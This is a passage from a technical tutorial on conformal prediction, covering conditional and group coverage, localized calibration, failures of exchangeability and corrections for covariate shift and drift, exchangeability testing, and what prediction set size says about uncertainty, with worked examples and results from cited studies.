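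The argument holds however well behaved P is, so even a clever method must return large sets for ordinary data, not only for strange distributions. The sets are uninformative under P simply because the method must also cover P′.

Digital images don't strictly satisfy the premise about zero probability, because the number of possible pixel patterns is finite. But the proof still works approximately when the probability of one exact image is far below 1/n, as it is for photographs.

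The theorem rules out only a guarantee of coverage at every input that holds for all distributions. A good score can still have nearly equal coverage at all inputs on the data a user meets, and the textbook regression interval has exactly equal coverage when its assumptions are true. To get a guarantee, one must therefore either ask for less than coverage at every input or assume something about the distribution.

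### Calibration within groups and classes

The hospital can fix the low coverage for children by calibrating their scans separately, provided it plans this in advance. The children's threshold then comes only from children's scores, so it rises and their coverage goes from 60% to at least 90%. The adults' threshold falls, so their prediction sets shrink and their coverage drops from 93.3% to about 90%.

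Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this works for any division of the inputs into groups that does not depend on the calibration data. If all the examples are exchangeable, those in one group are exchangeable among themselves, so the rank argument applies within the group. Each group also needs enough calibration examples. With α = 0.1, a group with fewer than nine gets an infinite threshold, so its prediction sets contain every label. A group with 19 has the wide Beta(18, 2) distribution of coverage, however many examples the other groups have.

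Patients can also be grouped by their true label, which matters if those with one rare disease account for most of the misses. Because the label of a new scan is unknown, the method tests every possible label, each against its own threshold. It includes "pneumonia", for example, if that label's score is no larger than the threshold computed from calibration scans of patients with pneumonia. Coverage is then at least 1 − α among the patients with each disease. A disease with too few calibration examples appears in every prediction set, which preserves coverage but can make the sets inconveniently large when there are many rare diseases.

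Both schemes are cases of Mondrian conformal prediction, in which a user-defined function assigns each input-label pair to a group and each group has its own threshold.

Within each group, coverage is still only an average. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine the gaps that remain after separate calibration for groups such as women and men. For example, in two occupations with equal numbers of women and men in each, coverage could be 95% for women and 85% for men in one occupation and the reverse in the other. Both sexes would then have exactly 90% coverage overall, despite a ten-point gap in each occupation. Adding occupation to the grouping would solve this, but every extra variable divides the calibration data further. Their method, Tilted Mondrian, keeps the coarse groups and adjusts the scores inside them. Within an occupation, it raises the scores of the sex with higher coverage and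 lowers those of the other, while calibration by sex preserves the guarantee for each sex overall. This shrinks the gaps within occupations but does not guarantee coverage for each combination of sex and occupation.

### Covering every large group at once

Since nobody can list all the relevant groups, Barber and colleagues considered a guarantee of at least 1 − α coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, any subgroup comprising at least a tenth of the patients would have at least 95% coverage, however the subgroup is defined.

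A crude way to get this is to run ordinary conformal prediction at the error level αδ, here 0.5%. Even if every miss falls in the same tenth of the population, the error rate there is only 5%. This makes the prediction sets larger. If the errors of a regression model are normally distributed, a 99.5% interval is 43% wider than a 95% interval.

Barber and colleagues proved that for continuous inputs and real-valued labels, no method can do substantially better. In the normal example, the lower limit on the average length, as Angelopoulos and colleagues state it, is exactly the length of the 99.5% interval. The limit is this high because "every group" includes groups that nobody would care about. In a very large pool of examples where no two inputs are the same, the tenth with the most unusual labels is also a group of inputs. The method must give that group 95% coverage, so its intervals have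 to be wide enough for very unusual labels. A calibration set drawn from such a pool is practically indistinguishable from one drawn from the original distribution, so the intervals must be just as wide for the original distribution.

This suggests restricting the groups to simple shapes. Barber and colleagues adapt split conformal prediction to provide coverage within such groups, including the set of all patients within some distance of a given patient. How much larger the prediction sets become depends on how rich the family of groups is. Another relaxation, which Colombo reviews, uses a weighting function over the inputs and requires the difference between actual and nominal coverage to average to zero under that weighting. If the function equals 1 for children and 0 for adults, this requires nominal coverage among children. Smooth weightings can express gradual differences, such as those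 with age, that a division into groups would handle badly.

### Localized calibration

Localized methods compute the threshold mainly from calibration examples that resemble the test input. A kernel weights nearby examples heavily and distant ones little or not at all, and its bandwidth h determines how far "nearby" extends. Weighting by distance from the test input disturbs the symmetry between the test example and the calibration examples. The randomly localized version avoids this by drawing a random centre close to the test input and measuring all distances from that centre, including the test input's own. Marginal coverage then holds exactly, without further assumptions.

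Conrad, Isaev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Validity*, worked out how close this method comes to conditional coverage with a finite calibration set. With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the coverage error at inputs within distance h of the centre is at most a constant times

h^β + √(log(4/δ) / (n·p·h^d)),

plus a further term that is smaller when there are enough nearby examples. Here d is the number of input dimensions and p is a lower limit on the density of the inputs. The exponent β, between 0 and 1, describes how smoothly the distribution of scores changes from one input to the next. The first term is the error from treating neighbours as if they were the same as the test input, and it grows with h. The second comes from having few neighbours, and it grows as h shrinks.

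The impossibility theorem does not rule out these bounds because their assumptions exclude the contaminated distribution P′. The data must be i.i.d., and the density of inputs must be at least p throughout their range. The scores must have a bounded density at each input. Most importantly, the distribution of scores must change gradually with the input. When the input moves by a distance r, the probability that the score is at most any given value can change by no more than a constant times r^β. A sudden jump at a single input, like the planted pair (x, y), violates this condition. By the contamination argument, no finite sample can confirm the smoothness, so a user has to justify it from knowledge of the subject.

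Dimension is the greater obstacle. With the best bandwidth, the error shrinks roughly like n^(−β/(2β+d)). For β = 1 and a single input variable, halving the error takes 8 times as much calibration data. With ten variables it takes 4,096 times as much, and with the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image the factor has more than 900 digits. Localization on raw pixels is therefore infeasible, though it may work on a short summary of the image. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) develops a localized extension for smooth, low-dimensional inputs but keeps marginal calibration as its main framework because it also handles high-dimensional inputs.

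Conrad and colleagues show that the h^β term vanishes if the ideal version of the score has the same (1 − α)-quantile at every input. The score of conformalized quantile regression has this property when its quantile estimates are perfect. The remaining error comes from limited calibration data and imperfect training of the score, so training the model better makes coverage more even.

Having few neighbours also makes the size of the prediction sets unstable. Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction*, point out that a user has only one calibration set, and that the size of a localized method's prediction sets can vary greatly with the calibration set used. They stabilize the threshold with labelled data from a related task and unlabelled data from the task at hand. In their medical example, there are many labels for low-risk patients but few for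 high-risk patients. Giving more weight to data from the related task makes the set sizes more stable, but marginal coverage is then no longer exact and depends on how similar the two tasks are.

A user still needs to measure conditional coverage, whichever method they pick. This is easy for a group known in advance. If the true coverage among children is 60%, a test on 100 labelled children's scans estimates it with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, enough to distinguish it from 90%. Finding a badly covered group that nobody suspected is harder. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers new measures for this and an open-source package, covmetrics.

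Colombo suggests another measure, the variance of coverage across inputs, estimated from the share of covered examples among each input's nearest neighbours. A smaller variance gives a tighter bound on how many inputs can have low coverage. On CIFAR-10, with a target of 95%, the estimate for ordinary split conformal prediction was 0.007. Without the allowance for estimation error, this implies that at least 90% of inputs have coverage of about 70% or more, whereas marginal coverage alone implies only 50%. The true variance may well be smaller, because each local estimate averages only a few neighbours and much of the 0.007 could be sampling noise.

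## Exchangeability, and what happens when it fails

The rank argument behind the coverage guarantee depends on exchangeability. Random variables Z₁, …, Zₘ are exchangeable if, for every reordering σ of the numbers 1 to m,

(Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(m)) has the same joint distribution as (Z₁, …, Zₘ).

In conformal prediction, each Zᵢ is an input paired with its label, and m = n + 1 because there are n calibration examples and one test example.

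### Exchangeable and non-exchangeable data

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but independence isn't necessary. Suppose an urn holds three red balls and two blue ones, and we draw two without replacement. Red then blue has probability 3/5 × 2/4 = 0.3, and blue then red has probability 2/5 × 3/4 = 0.3. The order doesn't affect the probability, but the draws are dependent, because the second ball is red with probability 2/4 if the first was red and 3/4 if it was blue.

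Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that mixtures of exchangeable distributions are also exchangeable. Suppose a hospital picks one of two scanners at random and uses it for every image. If the first image is blurred, later ones are more likely to be blurred too, but reordering the images doesn't change their joint distribution. If the hospital calibrates on one scanner and then switches to the other, the order matters because the test images come from a different scanner, so exchangeability fails.

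A drifting time series isn't exchangeable. In the extreme case, each day's score is higher than the previous day's, so a threshold taken from earlier scores never covers the newest one. A series without drift usually isn't exchangeable either. Each day's temperature may have the same distribution, but Monday's resembles Tuesday's more than Friday's, and shuffling the days would destroy that pattern.

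### What has to be exchangeable

The theorem requires the calibration and test examples to be exchangeable given the trained model and the score function. It places no condition on the training data by themselves, so a hospital may use a network trained on another country's scans, provided its own calibration and future scans are exchangeable. The simplest way to meet the requirement is for the calibration and test examples to be exchangeable and independent of the training data. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it is also enough for the training, calibration and test data together to be exchangeable.

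Calibrating on training examples fails because calibration and test examples must be exchangeable given the trained model. If all the data are i.i.d., the training examples and a new example are exchangeable before conditioning on the model, but not after, because the model was fitted to the training examples and not to the new one. A threshold computed from training scores is therefore too low. Putting different scans of one patient in both the training and calibration sets is a milder form of the same mistake when future patients will all be new.

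Choosing the score on the calibration set has a similar effect. Suppose ten candidate scores have the same distribution but independent values, and a user with 19 calibration images and a 90% target keeps the score with the lowest threshold. The true coverage is the lowest of ten draws from the Beta(18, 2) distribution, which averages about 78%. With 1,000 calibration images, the same choice lowers average coverage by only about 1.5 points. Real candidate scores tend to be correlated, which reduces the loss, and choosing the score on separate data removes it.

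### Breaches after calibration

A careful user can avoid these two mistakes, but the test examples may still differ from the calibration examples. One cause is selection. If doctors consult the system only about scans they find difficult, the calibration set should contain only such scans. Election forecasting has the same problem, because the counties that report first are not a random sample. Barber, Candès and colleagues (*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, 2022) simulated this with data from the 2020 US presidential election. They used 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in Democratic votes in the other 1,957. Ordinary 90% conformal intervals around a linear regression covered 74.3% of the true values.

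Selection can also depend on the data already collected, for instance when engineers use a model to decide which designs to test next. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) treats this as a separate kind of shift, called feedback covariate shift, because the test distribution depends on which examples were drawn earlier. The usual corrections assume that the test distribution is fixed in advance.

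The data distribution can drift without anyone deciding to change it, for example when scanners age, diseases spread or prices change. This drift can lower or raise coverage. If the noise in the labels grows over time, test scores tend to exceed the threshold too often, but if the noise shrinks, coverage rises above the target.

Altering test inputs on purpose usually does more damage, because the attacker chooses changes that raise the true label's score. Such changes removed most of the coverage in Gendler and colleagues' experiment. The shift can also come from the context a model is given, even when the question is unchanged. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) reports that coverage for language models calibrated on solo answers fell from 90% to 74% when the models were shown unanimous wrong answers from other agents.

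### Weights for a known change in the inputs

Several methods handle failures of exchangeability by replacing it with another assumption. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of labels for any given input doesn't. For example, a clinic might see more children than the hospital that supplied the calibration data, but a given scan would have the same probability of each diagnosis in both places.

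Let w(x) be the likelihood ratio, the probability density of input x in the test population divided by its density in the calibration population. The method gives calibration example i the weight

pᵢ(x) = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)),

where x is the test input. The threshold is the smallest t for which the calibration scores up to t have a total weight of at least 1 − α. The test example keeps the remaining weight, w(x) divided by the same sum, as if it had an infinite score. If the calibration weights never add up to 1 − α, the threshold is infinite. With all ratios equal, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

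The proof conditions on the values of the n + 1 examples, but not on which one is the test example. Under exchangeability, each has probability 1/(n+1) of being the test example. Under covariate shift, the probability is proportional to w, since an example whose input is five times as common in the test population as in the calibration population is five times as likely to be the test example as one whose input is equally common in both. The weighted threshold accounts for these unequal probabilities, so coverage is again at least 1 − α.

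Suppose that 10% of the hospital's patients are children, but half of the clinic's are. The ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a child and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for an adult. Constant factors cancel, so the weights can be 9 and 1. Take the 19 calibration scores from the earlier example, and let the two that belong to children be 0.62 and 0.90. For an adult at the clinic, the weights add up to 17 + 18 + 1 = 36. The scores up to the old threshold of 0.71 have 26/36, or 72%, of the weight, which is less than the required 90%, so the new threshold is 0.90. For a child, the total is 44, and the test example has 9/44, or about 20%, of the weight. The calibration scores have only the other 80%, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every label.

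The sets become this large because two children have to stand in for half of the clinic's patients. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ))² / (w(X₁)² + … + w(Xₙ)²),

which here is 35²/179, or about 7 examples instead of 19.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five input variables. They created a shift by resampling the test data. The table gives average coverage over 5,000 random splits, with a target of 90%.

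| Test data | Weights | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Not shifted | none | 90.2% |
| Shifted | none | 82.2% |
| Shifted | true likelihood ratio | 90.8% |
| Shifted | estimated likelihood ratio | 91.0% |

To estimate the ratio w(x), Tibshirani and colleagues trained a classifier to tell calibration inputs from unlabelled test inputs. If the classifier gives input x a probability p of being a test input, then p/(1 − p) is proportional to w(x). Both logistic regression and random forests worked. In about 2% of cases, though, a random forest returned a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they capped the probabilities at 0.99. The ratio is much harder to estimate for images with thousands of pixels than for their data, which had five variables, and the theorem doesn't cover errors in the estimate.

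The method also needs every kind of test input to be possible in the calibration population. Otherwise the ratio is infinite, and no reweighting of the calibration examples can represent those inputs. Adversarial images often fail this requirement, because an attacker can produce pixel patterns that never occur in clean photographs.

Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the theorem to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, using the ratio of the joint densities before and after the change. Users can rarely estimate that ratio except under covariate shift or label shift. Under label shift, for example, diseases may become more or less common, but each still produces the same kinds of scans.

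If the hospital expects only the proportion of children to change, it can avoid likelihood ratios by calibrating children and adults separately. Coverage of at least 90% in each group implies coverage of at least 90% in any mixture of them, as long as the distribution of scans within each group stays the same.

### A limit on the coverage lost

Often the user doesn't know the likelihood ratio, only that recent data are more relevant than old data. Barber and colleagues let the user assign each calibration example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 before seeing the data. Dividing each weight by 1 + w₁ + … + wₙ gives the normalised weights w̃ᵢ. For a general score, *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives the threshold as the smallest q for which the examples with sᵢ ≤ q have a total normalised weight of at least 1 − α.

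Let Z be the whole sequence of calibration and test examples, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with example i and the test example swapped. The total-variation distance d_TV between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Barber and colleagues proved that

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ d_TV(Z, Zⁱ).

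The proof swaps the test example with example i with probability w̃ᵢ, and otherwise leaves it in place. In any list of n + 1 scores, those above the weighted (1 − α)-quantile have at most α of the weight. If swaps didn't change the distribution, the test example's score would therefore be among them with probability at most α. Each swap can raise that probability by at most d_TV(Z, Zⁱ), and averaging over the positions gives the bound.

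With equal weights, the inequality also bounds how much coverage ordinary conformal prediction can lose. If the examples are independent, d_TV(Z, Zⁱ) is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of example i and the test example. If every calibration example's distribution is within 0.02 of the test example's, a 90% target still guarantees at least 86% coverage.

Barber and colleagues prove a stronger version that uses the distances between the original and swapped lists of scores. If a new scanner prints a date in the corner of each image, the old and new images are perfectly distinguishable, and the first bound is useless. But if the network ignores that corner, the scores keep their distribution and no coverage is lost.

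When the distribution drifts, a natural choice is to multiply the weight by a factor r below 1 for each step into the past. If the distribution moves by at most η per step in total variation, the loss of coverage is at most 2η/(1 − r), which is 2 percentage points for η = 0.0001 and r = 0.99. If the distribution instead changed suddenly k steps ago, the loss is at most rᵏ, so with r = 0.99 the bound falls below 5 percentage points after about 300 new examples.

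Faster forgetting can make the threshold infinite. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Time Series*, point out that the test example's own normalised weight always exceeds 1 − r, however long the history. With r = 0.9, that weight is above 10%, so a 90% target always gives an infinite threshold.

Barber and colleagues tested the weights on 3,444 observations from the Australian electricity market between 1996 and 1999, predicting the transfer of electricity between two states. They used full conformal prediction with a 90% target and r = 0.99. As a control, they shuffled the observations, which makes them exchangeable.

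| Method | Coverage, original order | Interval width, original order | Coverage, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.2% | 0.565 | 89.9% |
| Weighted threshold | 89.0% | 0.606 | 90.8% |
| Weighted threshold and weighted model fitting | 89.3% | 0.527 | 90.8% |

The shuffled column is good evidence that the order of the data, not the model, caused the original shortfall. The last row shows that a model fitted mainly to recent data can restore most of the coverage with narrower intervals.

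Unlike estimated likelihood ratios, fixed weights keep coverage at least 1 − α if the data turn out to be exchangeable. But the user usually can't calculate the distances in the bound. Setting every weight to zero removes the coverage loss but makes every prediction set infinite, so the weights have to reflect some knowledge of how the data change.

### Dependent data without drift

If a series is dependent but doesn't drift, ordinary split conformal prediction may need no repair. Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, assume that every example has the same distribution, and prove coverage of at least

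1 − α − ε_cal − δ_cal − ε_test.

The first two penalties, ε_cal and δ_cal, concern the calibration data. For any cut-off that depends only on the training data, the share of calibration scores below it must be within ε_cal of the true probability of a score falling below it, except with probability at most δ_cal. The last penalty, ε_test, is the most that the test example's dependence on the training data can change its chance of scoring below such a cut-off. If the penalties are 2, 1 and 1 percentage points, a 90% target guarantees at least 86% coverage.

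These penalties are small when the dependence between observations fades quickly enough for the calibration period to include the series' usual range of behaviour. Oliveira and colleagues show this for stationary β-mixing processes, in which examples far apart in time are nearly independent. These include many Markov chains and standard models of financial volatility. A month of calibration data from summer doesn't cover the range of behaviour needed for a test in winter, however many measurements it contains.

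Thinning the data, for example by keeping every tenth calibration score, makes the remaining scores less dependent but also leaves fewer of them. Diquigiovanni and colleagues found that it therefore has no net benefit, in theory or in simulations. They give their own coverage bound for dependent data, and note that its conditions can't be verified from the data without further assumptions.

Adaptive conformal inference makes the next prediction set larger after a miss and smaller after a success. The long-run share of sets that contain the true label then approaches the target for any sequence of data, even one with drift. The method needs the true label after each prediction, possibly with a delay, and its guarantee is weaker than marginal coverage. A system that returned every label for nine predictions out of ten and the empty set for the tenth would also meet a long-run target of 90%,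 even though its users would know in advance that every tenth set was wrong.

### Small changes to all examples, large changes to a few

For altered inputs, a limit on the size of the change is more useful than a limit on how distinguishable the new data are. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) combine the two limits in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*. In their model, every test example may move by up to ε, and a share of at most ρ may change in any way. For a given ε, the Lévy–Prokhorov distance is the smallest share of examples that must move farther than ε to turn one distribution into the other. With ε = 0 it is the total-variation distance, and with ρ = 0 every example stays within ε of a clean one.

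Suppose the score has Lipschitz constant L, so that moving an example by ε changes its score by at most Lε. Aolaritei and colleagues show that the highest possible β-quantile of the shifted scores is

Quant(β + ρ) + Lε,

where Quant refers to the clean scores. The large changes raise the quantile level by ρ, and the small ones add a fixed amount to the threshold. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the same construction for safe planning in changed environments. For an unadjusted threshold q, the lowest possible coverage is F(q − Lε) − ρ, where F(t) is the probability that a clean score is at most t.

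The adjustment also works for a finite calibration set. The threshold is the calibration score of rank ⌈(n+1)(1 − α + ρ)⌉ plus Lε. The unaltered test example's score is at most that calibration score with probability at least 1 − α + ρ. A change of size at most ε adds at most Lε to the score, and a larger change happens with probability at most ρ, so coverage is at least 1 − α.

In the 19-image example with α = 0.1, let ρ = 0.05 and Lε = 0.05. The rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, the score at that rank is 0.90, and adding Lε gives a threshold of 0.95. The prediction set for the test image grows from {cat, dog} to {cat, dog, fox}. With the small changes alone, the threshold would be 0.76 and the set would stay the same. As ρ approaches α, the required rank approaches n + 1, and at ρ = α there is no finite threshold, because the large changes alone could cause errors at the full allowed rate α.

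Unlike likelihood ratios, this model allows test inputs that could never occur in the calibration population. It requires a score with a known Lipschitz constant L, and the user has to choose ε and ρ. Past data may suggest plausible values, but an attacker may exceed them. When ρ = 0, coverage holds because altering an input can raise the true label's score by at most Lε. Robust prediction sets rely on the same principle. Corrupted calibration data need a separate analysis because they change the threshold.

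### Testing for exchangeability in deployment

A permutation test can check whether the order of the data carries information. The user picks a statistic in advance, such as the average score of the latest three examples, and calculates it for the actual order and every reordering. The p-value is the share of orderings whose statistic is at least as large as that of the actual order. If the latest three of 22 labelled examples have the three highest scores, the p-value is 1/1,540, because there are 1,540 ways to choose which three come last. Under exchangeability, a p-value of τ or less has probability at most τ. For longer lists, a random sample of reorderings is enough.

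A deployed system needs to repeat such a test as data arrive, and Barber and colleagues point to sequential versions built on conformal p-values. A monitor computes a p-value for each newly labelled example relative to all the earlier ones. If the data are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed. The monitor starts with 1 unit of imaginary capital and bets that small p-values will be too common. It raises an alarm if the capital reaches 100 units. Under exchangeability the bets are fair, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

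Computing the scores requires true labels, which often arrive late or never. Without labels, a monitor can still compare the inputs, for instance by checking whether a classifier can distinguish new scans from calibration scans. This may well detect a new scanner, but it can't detect a change in which diagnoses go with the same scans.

A test can pass even when coverage has dropped. Suppose coverage has fallen from 90% to 85%, and the hospital audits 100 labelled scans. To keep the false alarm rate below 5%, it should raise the alarm only if 16 or more prediction sets exclude the true label. With true coverage of 85%, this test would fail to detect the drop about 57% of the time. An audit of 1,000 scans would almost certainly detect it. Even a large audit can detect only the departures from exchangeability that affect its test statistic. For example, a test based on the average score could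 miss a drop confined to a rare disease, because such a drop hardly changes the average.

A test that rejects exchangeability doesn't prove that coverage is poor, either. Barber and colleagues give an example in which a yes-or-no label has probability 0.51 of being "yes" at even positions and 0.49 at odd ones. With enough data, a test that compares neighbouring labels will almost certainly reject exchangeability, but ordinary conformal prediction loses at most 4 percentage points of coverage because swapping any two examples barely changes the distribution. Barber and colleagues consider it an important open question whether one can tell from the data that a violation is large enough to matter.

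All these tests use data that have already arrived, so they cannot detect changes made by an attacker who starts altering images later. A user who wants coverage on the altered images has to assume some limit on the alterations before seeing them.

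## Prediction set size and what it says about uncertainty

When two inputs go through the same model with the same threshold, a larger prediction set roughly indicates greater model uncertainty, because a set grows when more labels score below the threshold. But the coverage theorem doesn't limit set size, which also depends on the score function, the error level α and the calibration set.

A small set can also be wrong. The network that labelled an altered image of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence gave "panda" a probability of at most 0.7%. With the LAC score and the earlier threshold of 0.71, its prediction set would contain only "gibbon".

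### What determines the average size

Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth (2024), in *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets*, derived an exact formula for the average size with i.i.d. data. A label with score r enters the prediction set exactly when at most k − 1 calibration scores are below r. Let F(r) be the probability that a random calibration score is below r. The number of calibration scores below r then has a binomial distribution, so

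P(y ∈ C(x)) = P(Binomial(n, F(s(x, y))) ≤ k − 1).

Adding these probabilities over all labels gives the expected size for input x, and averaging over inputs gives the overall expected size.

With the 19 calibration images of the earlier example, k is 18. A label whose score exceeds 80% of true-label scores has a 92% chance of entering the set, and one whose score exceeds 95% of them has a 25% chance. With 1,000 calibration images, these chances are almost 100% and 0%. More calibration data therefore make the sets more predictable, but their average size may rise or fall, depending on the distribution of the scores. Raising α can shrink the sets but never enlarge them.

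The choice of score can greatly affect the size of prediction sets. Dhillon and colleagues trained random forests on ten classification datasets and averaged the set sizes over 1,000 random splits, with a coverage target of 90%. Four of the datasets show how much the results varied.

| Dataset (number of classes) | 0–1 score | LAC | APS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat (6) | 4.79 | 1.02 | 1.32 |
| Letter recognition (26) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 2.49 |
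| Sensorless drive (11) | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Card default (2) | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.36 |

The 0–1 score is 0 for the label that the model predicts and 1 for every other label, so each set contains either only the predicted label or all labels. On the Landsat data, some calibration sets led to one label for every input and others to all six, so the forest's accuracy must have been close to 90%. The LAC score needed hardly more than one label per input for the same coverage, so the 0–1 score's average of 4.79 labels does not mean that the inputs were very hard to classify.

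No score gives the smallest prediction sets on every dataset. Conformalized quantile regression gave much shorter intervals than the absolute residual score on blog comment data (1.39 versus 2.38), but longer ones on wing noise data (1.58 versus 1.39).

Developers can also train a network to produce small sets by simulating calibration on each batch of training data and penalising large sets. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (Correia, Massoli and colleagues, 2024) compared several such methods with ordinary training. On EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, one method cut the average size of APS sets from 3.40 labels to 2.36, but the network's accuracy fell from 86% to 83%.

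### A lower limit on size

If the input doesn't determine the label, even a perfect model needs larger sets. Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), measures how uncertain the label remains to someone who knows the input and the true probabilities. It is 0 bits if the input always determines the label, 1 bit if every input leaves two equally likely labels, and log₂ K bits if the input carries no information about K equally common labels.

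Correia and colleagues proved that for α below 0.5,

H(Y | X) ≤ h(α) + α log₂ K + E[log₂ |C(X)|],

where |C(X)| is the number of labels in the set, h(α) = −α log₂ α − (1−α) log₂(1−α), and the last logarithm counts as 0 for an empty set.

The bound follows from counting the bits needed to tell someone the true label when they already have the input and the prediction set. Telling them whether the set contains the label takes at most h(α) bits on average. Identifying the label then takes at most log₂ |C(X)| more bits if the set contains it, and at most log₂ K more if the set misses it, which happens with probability at most α. The entropy can't exceed the average total.

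Rearranging the inequality gives a minimum for the average logarithm of set size. With ten labels and α = 0.1, the first two terms on the right add up to 0.80 bits. If every input leaves two equally likely labels, the average logarithm must be at least 0.20, which implies an average size of at least 1.15 labels, counting empty sets as one. The true minimum is 1.8, because each label adds 0.5 to the coverage. If the input carries no information, the bound gives 5.7 labels and the true minimum is 9. The bound is quite loose in both cases, and it places no limit on size when the entropy is below 0.80 bits.

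High entropy forces the sets to be large, but they can also be large when entropy is low. The ten-class classifier with random scores returned nine labels on average, and would do so even if every image were perfectly clear.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) obtains limits in both directions by considering how much the sets shrink when the model receives an extra feature. It assigns a penalty of 1 for each label in the set and 1/λ for leaving out the true label. The set with the smallest average penalty then contains every label whose true probability is at least λ, which is the LAC set of a perfect model. With the earlier cut-off of 0.29, leaving out the true label adds as much penalty as including 3.4 extra labels. At a given λ, the information gained from the feature is how much it lowers the smallest possible average penalty.

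Zhang and Bates proved that the reduction in average LAC set size from adding a feature lies between the gains at two values of λ, the calibrated cut-offs with and without the feature. The limits also include corrections for model error and differences in coverage. With a perfect model and plenty of calibration data, an extra feature therefore can't make the sets larger on average, but with a real model it can. When the calibration sets were small, a blurred or noisy version of a feature sometimes appeared to shrink the sets more than the original did.

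Mutual information, the standard measure of how much a feature reveals about a label, is the average of these gains over all λ from 0 to 1. Set size at a fixed α reflects only a narrow range of λ, so the two measures can rank features differently. Zhang and Bates selected features one at a time on CIFAR-100. Their LAC sets averaged 12.7 labels when they chose features by set size and 13.8 when they chose them by mutual information.

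### Ambiguous labels and ignorant models

A prediction set for a handwritten digit might be {3, 8} because the digit is so badly written that people disagree about it, or because the network is poorly trained even though the digit is clear. More training data can help only in the second case. Statisticians call uncertainty from randomness in the labels aleatoric and uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic. The size of a prediction set doesn't distinguish between them.

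Chau and colleagues therefore treat the output of conformal prediction as a measure of total uncertainty, which combines the randomness of the labels, the model's errors and the limits of the calibration data. In a controlled study, they increased the amount of training and calibration data. When the labels were partly random, the measured uncertainty levelled off above zero, at the value for a perfect model. In a comparison case where the input determined the label, the measured uncertainty was zero for a perfect model with unlimited calibration data.

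If prediction sets shrink when the model is retrained on more data, some of their earlier size was due to too little training data. If they stay large, the labels may be ambiguous or the model may be the wrong kind for the task. With methods that protect against altered inputs, a loose certificate also enlarges the sets, even when the model is accurate.

### Errors among one-label sets

If a diagnostic system has 90% coverage, that figure is an average over prediction sets of all sizes, and the errors may be concentrated in the small sets. When the system returns a single diagnosis, the chance that it is right may therefore be lower than 90%.

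For problems with two labels, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, worked out the error rate of one-label sets. An empty set is always an error and a set with both labels never is. If the overall error rate is exactly α, then

α = P(empty) + P(error | one label) × P(one label),

and therefore

P(error | one label) = (α − P(empty)) / P(one label).

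With α = 0.10, about 100 of the prediction sets for 1,000 scans will miss the true label. Suppose 20 of the sets are empty, 600 contain one label and 380 contain both labels. All the empty sets miss the true label and none of the two-label sets do, so about 80 of the 600 one-label sets are wrong, an error rate of about 13.3%. If no sets were empty and only 200 contained one label, about half of those 200 would be wrong.

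This exact formula applies to the online smoothed setting, where the method breaks ties at random and, after each prediction, receives the true label and adds it to the data for the next one. The error probability is then exactly α for each prediction. In split conformal prediction, the threshold stays fixed, and close to half of all calibration sets give a true error rate above α.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues adjust for this by running the method at the stricter level

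α′ = α − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

With i.i.d. data, the overall error rate is then at most α for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets. For those calibration sets, the error rate of one-label prediction sets is at most (α − P(empty)) / P(one label), where both probabilities are for prediction sets produced at level α′. The published formula has α′ in the numerator, but its premise justifies only α.

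With n = 1,000 and α = δ = 0.1, the stricter level is 6.6%, and the threshold is the 935th calibration score. The Beta distribution of coverage gives the same guarantee with the 913th score, so it is the better choice for small sets.

A user can estimate the share of empty and one-label sets by counting them in a large batch, without knowing any true labels. The count also shows how many cases would stay undecided if the user accepted only one-label sets. In one experiment on 1,055 chemicals with a nearest-neighbour method, at most about 40% of the sets had one label at any error level, so at least about 60% of the cases would have needed another way to reach a decision.

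With more than two labels, sets of two or more can also miss the true label, so the formula gives only an upper limit on the error rate of one-label sets. Coverage can differ greatly between set sizes. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, grouped photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, by the size of their LAC sets. With a 152-layer network, coverage was 95% overall, as intended, but only about 75% in the worst group.

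### Empty sets

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret an empty set as a sign of novelty, meaning that the input is unlike the training data, and a set with both labels as a sign of ambiguity. The first interpretation makes sense for the score in their experiment on chemicals, which was the distance from the input to the nearest example with the candidate label. If an input is far from all known examples, every label has a high score and the set is empty.

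With other scores, the same interpretation can be wrong. LAC can return an empty set for a familiar but ambiguous input because the network spreads its confidence evenly over several labels, as in the earlier example with 0.25 for each of the four.

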